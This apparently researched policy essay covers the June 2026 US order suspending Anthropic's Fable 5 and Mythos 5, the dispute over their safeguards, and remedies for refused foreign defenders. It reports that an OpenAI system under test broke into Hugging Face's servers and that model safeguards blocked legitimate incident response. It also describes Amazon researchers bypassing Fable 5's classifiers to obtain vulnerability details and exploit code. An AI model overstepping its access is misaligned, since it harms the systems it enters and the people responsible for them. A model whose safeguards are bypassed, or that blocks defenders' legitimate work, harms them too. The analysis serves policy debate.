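A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release may be protecting the public, but it is also telling customers that the model is extraordinarily good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to a company that builds a bomb and then sells shelters to customers it picks, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI sells a competing product, so Altman had an interest in making the accusation. His comparison also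 leaves out the free credits that Anthropic gave Glasswing's members. OpenAI has since restricted the first release of its own most permissive models to small groups.

Almost no one could independently verify Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Neowin said there was no way to do so, but Britain's AISI had tested the model and confirmed its skill at attacking simulated networks. Outsiders can also check individual software flaws once Anthropic publishes them, and these checks have supported some of Anthropic's claims and weakened others.

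The conflict of interest can also lead a developer to understate danger. Anthropic earns more when it can sell a model widely. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company had submitted paperwork for a stock market listing shortly before the events of June. A company in that position has reason to describe its models as exceptionally powerful and its safeguards as exceptionally strong. Outside evaluators are the best check on both claims, and they would be more independent if the developer could not choose them, end their access or approve their reports.

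### The developers' replies

OpenAI answers the charge of favoritism with its policy of admitting defenders by objective criteria instead of picking them one by one. In late April, it also argued against restricting powerful models to a small group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). It preferred to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, while keeping safeguards and oversight. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* also calls for working through democratic institutions.

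Objective criteria prevent some abuses. If a photo ID and a security key are enough for admission, an OpenAI employee cannot reject an applicant for working at a rival. But someone still has to choose the criteria, and some of OpenAI's criteria require judgment. An automated check can also reject an eligible applicant without explanation.

Anthropic has defended its caution by citing the model's danger. It has also asked for a legal process that would let the government block unsafe releases, with rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. In June 2026, the government intervened without such a process.

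### The order of June 12

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The license requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some who worked on the safeguards.

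The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Older Claude models kept working. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, still had access to Mythos Preview a week later, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

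Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company said it understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

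The legal basis was new. Lutnick used a procedure in which the government tells a single company that it needs a license. US export rules normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner, but a Claude user receives the model's answers, not the model itself. Export control experts quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. A Harvard Law Review essay said it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

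The process was also closed. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who leads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Members of Congress told Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), that his action raised important questions for American AI in general.

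### The dispute over the safeguards

The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's largest investor and a member of Glasswing. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic did not deny this, but argued that the results were harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the Amazon researchers bypassed a safeguard but did not gain access to any of the capabilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

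Anthropic attributed the failure to the wide safety margin of its classifiers, which also block many requests that are probably harmless. A technique that gets only requests within this margin past the classifiers counts as a bypass, but it gives an attacker little. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

This is a good argument if the test is added risk, but Anthropic ran the comparisons itself while its main product was offline. The strongest outside support came from researchers at CAISI, who tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so it had little reason to favor the company. However, Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion in its own announcement.

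The government's case is harder to judge because the government published so little evidence. Officials could reasonably have feared that one bypass would lead to others. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Fable had been public for only three days, so the absence of a universal jailbreak was not very reassuring. A short suspension is also easier to reverse than a foreign intelligence service gaining a dangerous capability.

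But this reasoning does not explain a rule based on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, while most of the foreigners covered by the order were ordinary customers. Anthropic also objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so no company could release a new model if one such weakness were enough to force a recall.

### The partial return and the June 30 agreement

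On June 26, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls on Fable 5 did not change.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
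| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US organizations |
| July 1 | The public | Approved US organizations |

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than any filter. It also means the government had begun to do a developer's work, deciding one organization at a time who could have a restricted model. Lutnick described the recipients as "certain trusted partners" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

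Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also made several commitments:

- Government partners will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
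- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is unclear how much of it the government demanded as a condition. The new classifier hindered defenders by blocking more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier added very little safety.

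Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could have given officials and Anthropic a shared way to discuss the Amazon report in June. But the companies writing it are the ones that would have to recall their models, so an outside body should at least check how they score real cases.

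### Foreign defenders and two gatekeepers

After June 12, a foreign organization needed permission from both Anthropic and the US government. The European Union negotiated with the White House for access, and Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance," according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The June 26 list allowed a British engineer to use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a London hospital. A European Commission spokesperson had said emergency measures should not be "discriminatory against partners," as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported.

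The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest. The Next Web listed it among the members that the order cut off, but ENISA may not have had the model yet. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that in early June Anthropic and ENISA were still negotiating terms for secure access. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) confirmed on September 10 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after the first reports that the agency would join Glasswing. The order probably caused part of that delay, but the security negotiations would have taken time anyway.

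Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. The order covered all foreigners and ended up shutting out Americans too, which supports his view. But a hospital that loses a tool during an attack is just as exposed if nobody meant to harm it. French politicians responded to the order by calling for faster support for Mistral, Europe's main developer of frontier models. A domestic developer would reduce dependence on Washington only if its models were good enough for the work, and it too would control who gets access.

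The order also left companies unsure what the government would do next. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. During the June suspension, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met President Trump at a summit in France, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. These events don't prove that politics decided the outcome, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out because officials acted through an unpublished letter.

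OpenAI faced government control as well. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of the GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, and Axios reported that OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable. Signing up with both companies protects a foreign defender if one refuses access or makes a mistake, but protects it much less if Washington restricts both.

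A developer could prepare for another such order by recording its members' nationalities, so that it could suspend only the users the order covers. American defenders would then have kept their access in June. However, future orders against foreigners would also do less harm to the United States, and so might become more likely.

### Remedies for a refused hospital

Suppose the security team of a public hospital in Portugal applies for access to a restricted model to test the hospital's network, and the developer refuses. The hospital may lack a document the developer wants, the verification software may have made a mistake, or the US government may have barred foreign users. The table shows how six possible remedies would deal with each cause.

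| Remedy | Missing document | Verification mistake | US ban | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Shows the hospital what to get | No help | No help | The developer, which writes the criteria |
| Reasons and appeals | Helps if reviewers accept other evidence | Can correct it | No help | The reviewers |
| Independent accreditation | Helps if a Portuguese body can vouch | May avoid it | No help | The accreditor |
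| Shared decisions among developers | Helps if the common rules are flexible | May spread it | No help | The largest developers |
| Statutory process | Helps if the law covers refusals | Helps if the law covers refusals | Could narrow or shorten it | Legislators, regulators and courts |
| Government-run program | Another way in | Another way in | Depends on diplomacy | The government |

Publishing criteria takes little work, and Anthropic already lists the documents it accepts from testing teams. Published criteria help an applicant such as a hospital decide whether applying is worth the effort, and they let outsiders notice when a developer breaks its own rules. But a clear, objective criterion can still be unfair. The June order used nationality, which was a poor guide to whether someone was a defender.

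A hospital that the software has wrongly refused would be helped most by an appeal and a general reason for the refusal. A reviewer from outside the company would be more credible than an employee, but would see confidential details of the hospital's security and could overrule the developer's judgment about risk. Appeals also need deadlines, because a two-week review is too slow for a hospital under attack. To avoid such delays, Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, proposes emergency admission for qualified defenders, with a record of everything they do. Ondrejka works for a military software company and acknowledges a commercial interest in the rules. The proposal is for American defenders, but a developer could offer the same emergency admission to foreign hospitals it had checked in advance.

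Accreditation would let Portugal's cybersecurity agency vouch for the hospital, which it can judge much better than a company in San Francisco can. But the agency could abuse that role, for example by favoring state institutions over private clinics or refusing groups that criticize the government. This is another reason to let applicants apply directly as well.

If developers shared admission decisions, a hospital would have to prove its identity only once, but as with shared accreditation, one mistaken refusal would shut it out of every developer's program. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models while it waited for Mythos 5, which it might not have had if the companies had decided together. Developers would do better to share technical standards and evidence of fraud but keep deciding separately whom to admit.

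Only a statutory process deals directly with orders like the one Anthropic received in June. A law could require officials to explain their evidence in writing, get a technical review within days, consider narrower measures and let a court review the decision. It could also let defenders who already have access finish urgent work before a suspension takes effect. The Portuguese hospital might have no right to sue in an American court, but it would benefit if Anthropic could challenge the order. The main risk is that the law would make the government's power to block models permanent. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules so that only a few models get through.

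Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to run its own program and negotiate agreements that guarantee federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to current and future models. They argue that developers know too little about threats to national security, on which the government has classified intelligence. An agreement that covers future models would also give members more certainty than a developer's promise. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests a smaller role for the government, which would test models, pay for training and reward developers that support important defenders.

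The US program would not help a hospital in Portugal. Portugal or the EU could negotiate a similar agreement and pass the access on to hospitals, which would also save small teams from having to apply. But a government may give access to its intelligence agencies before its hospitals. In April, the NSA had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not.

The hospital would probably benefit most from a combination of a written reason for any refusal, a fast appeal and a national body that can vouch for it. These address the ordinary causes of refusal without giving any one organization the final say. None of them would help against another order like the one in June, so the hospital also needs a model that nobody else can switch off. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, had to use one in July after an OpenAI system under test broke into its servers. Ondrejka reports that the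 safeguards on commercial models blocked the investigation because the responders had to submit the attacker's commands for analysis. They turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. To do the same, a hospital would need suitable hardware and someone who knows how to use it, both in place before an attack.
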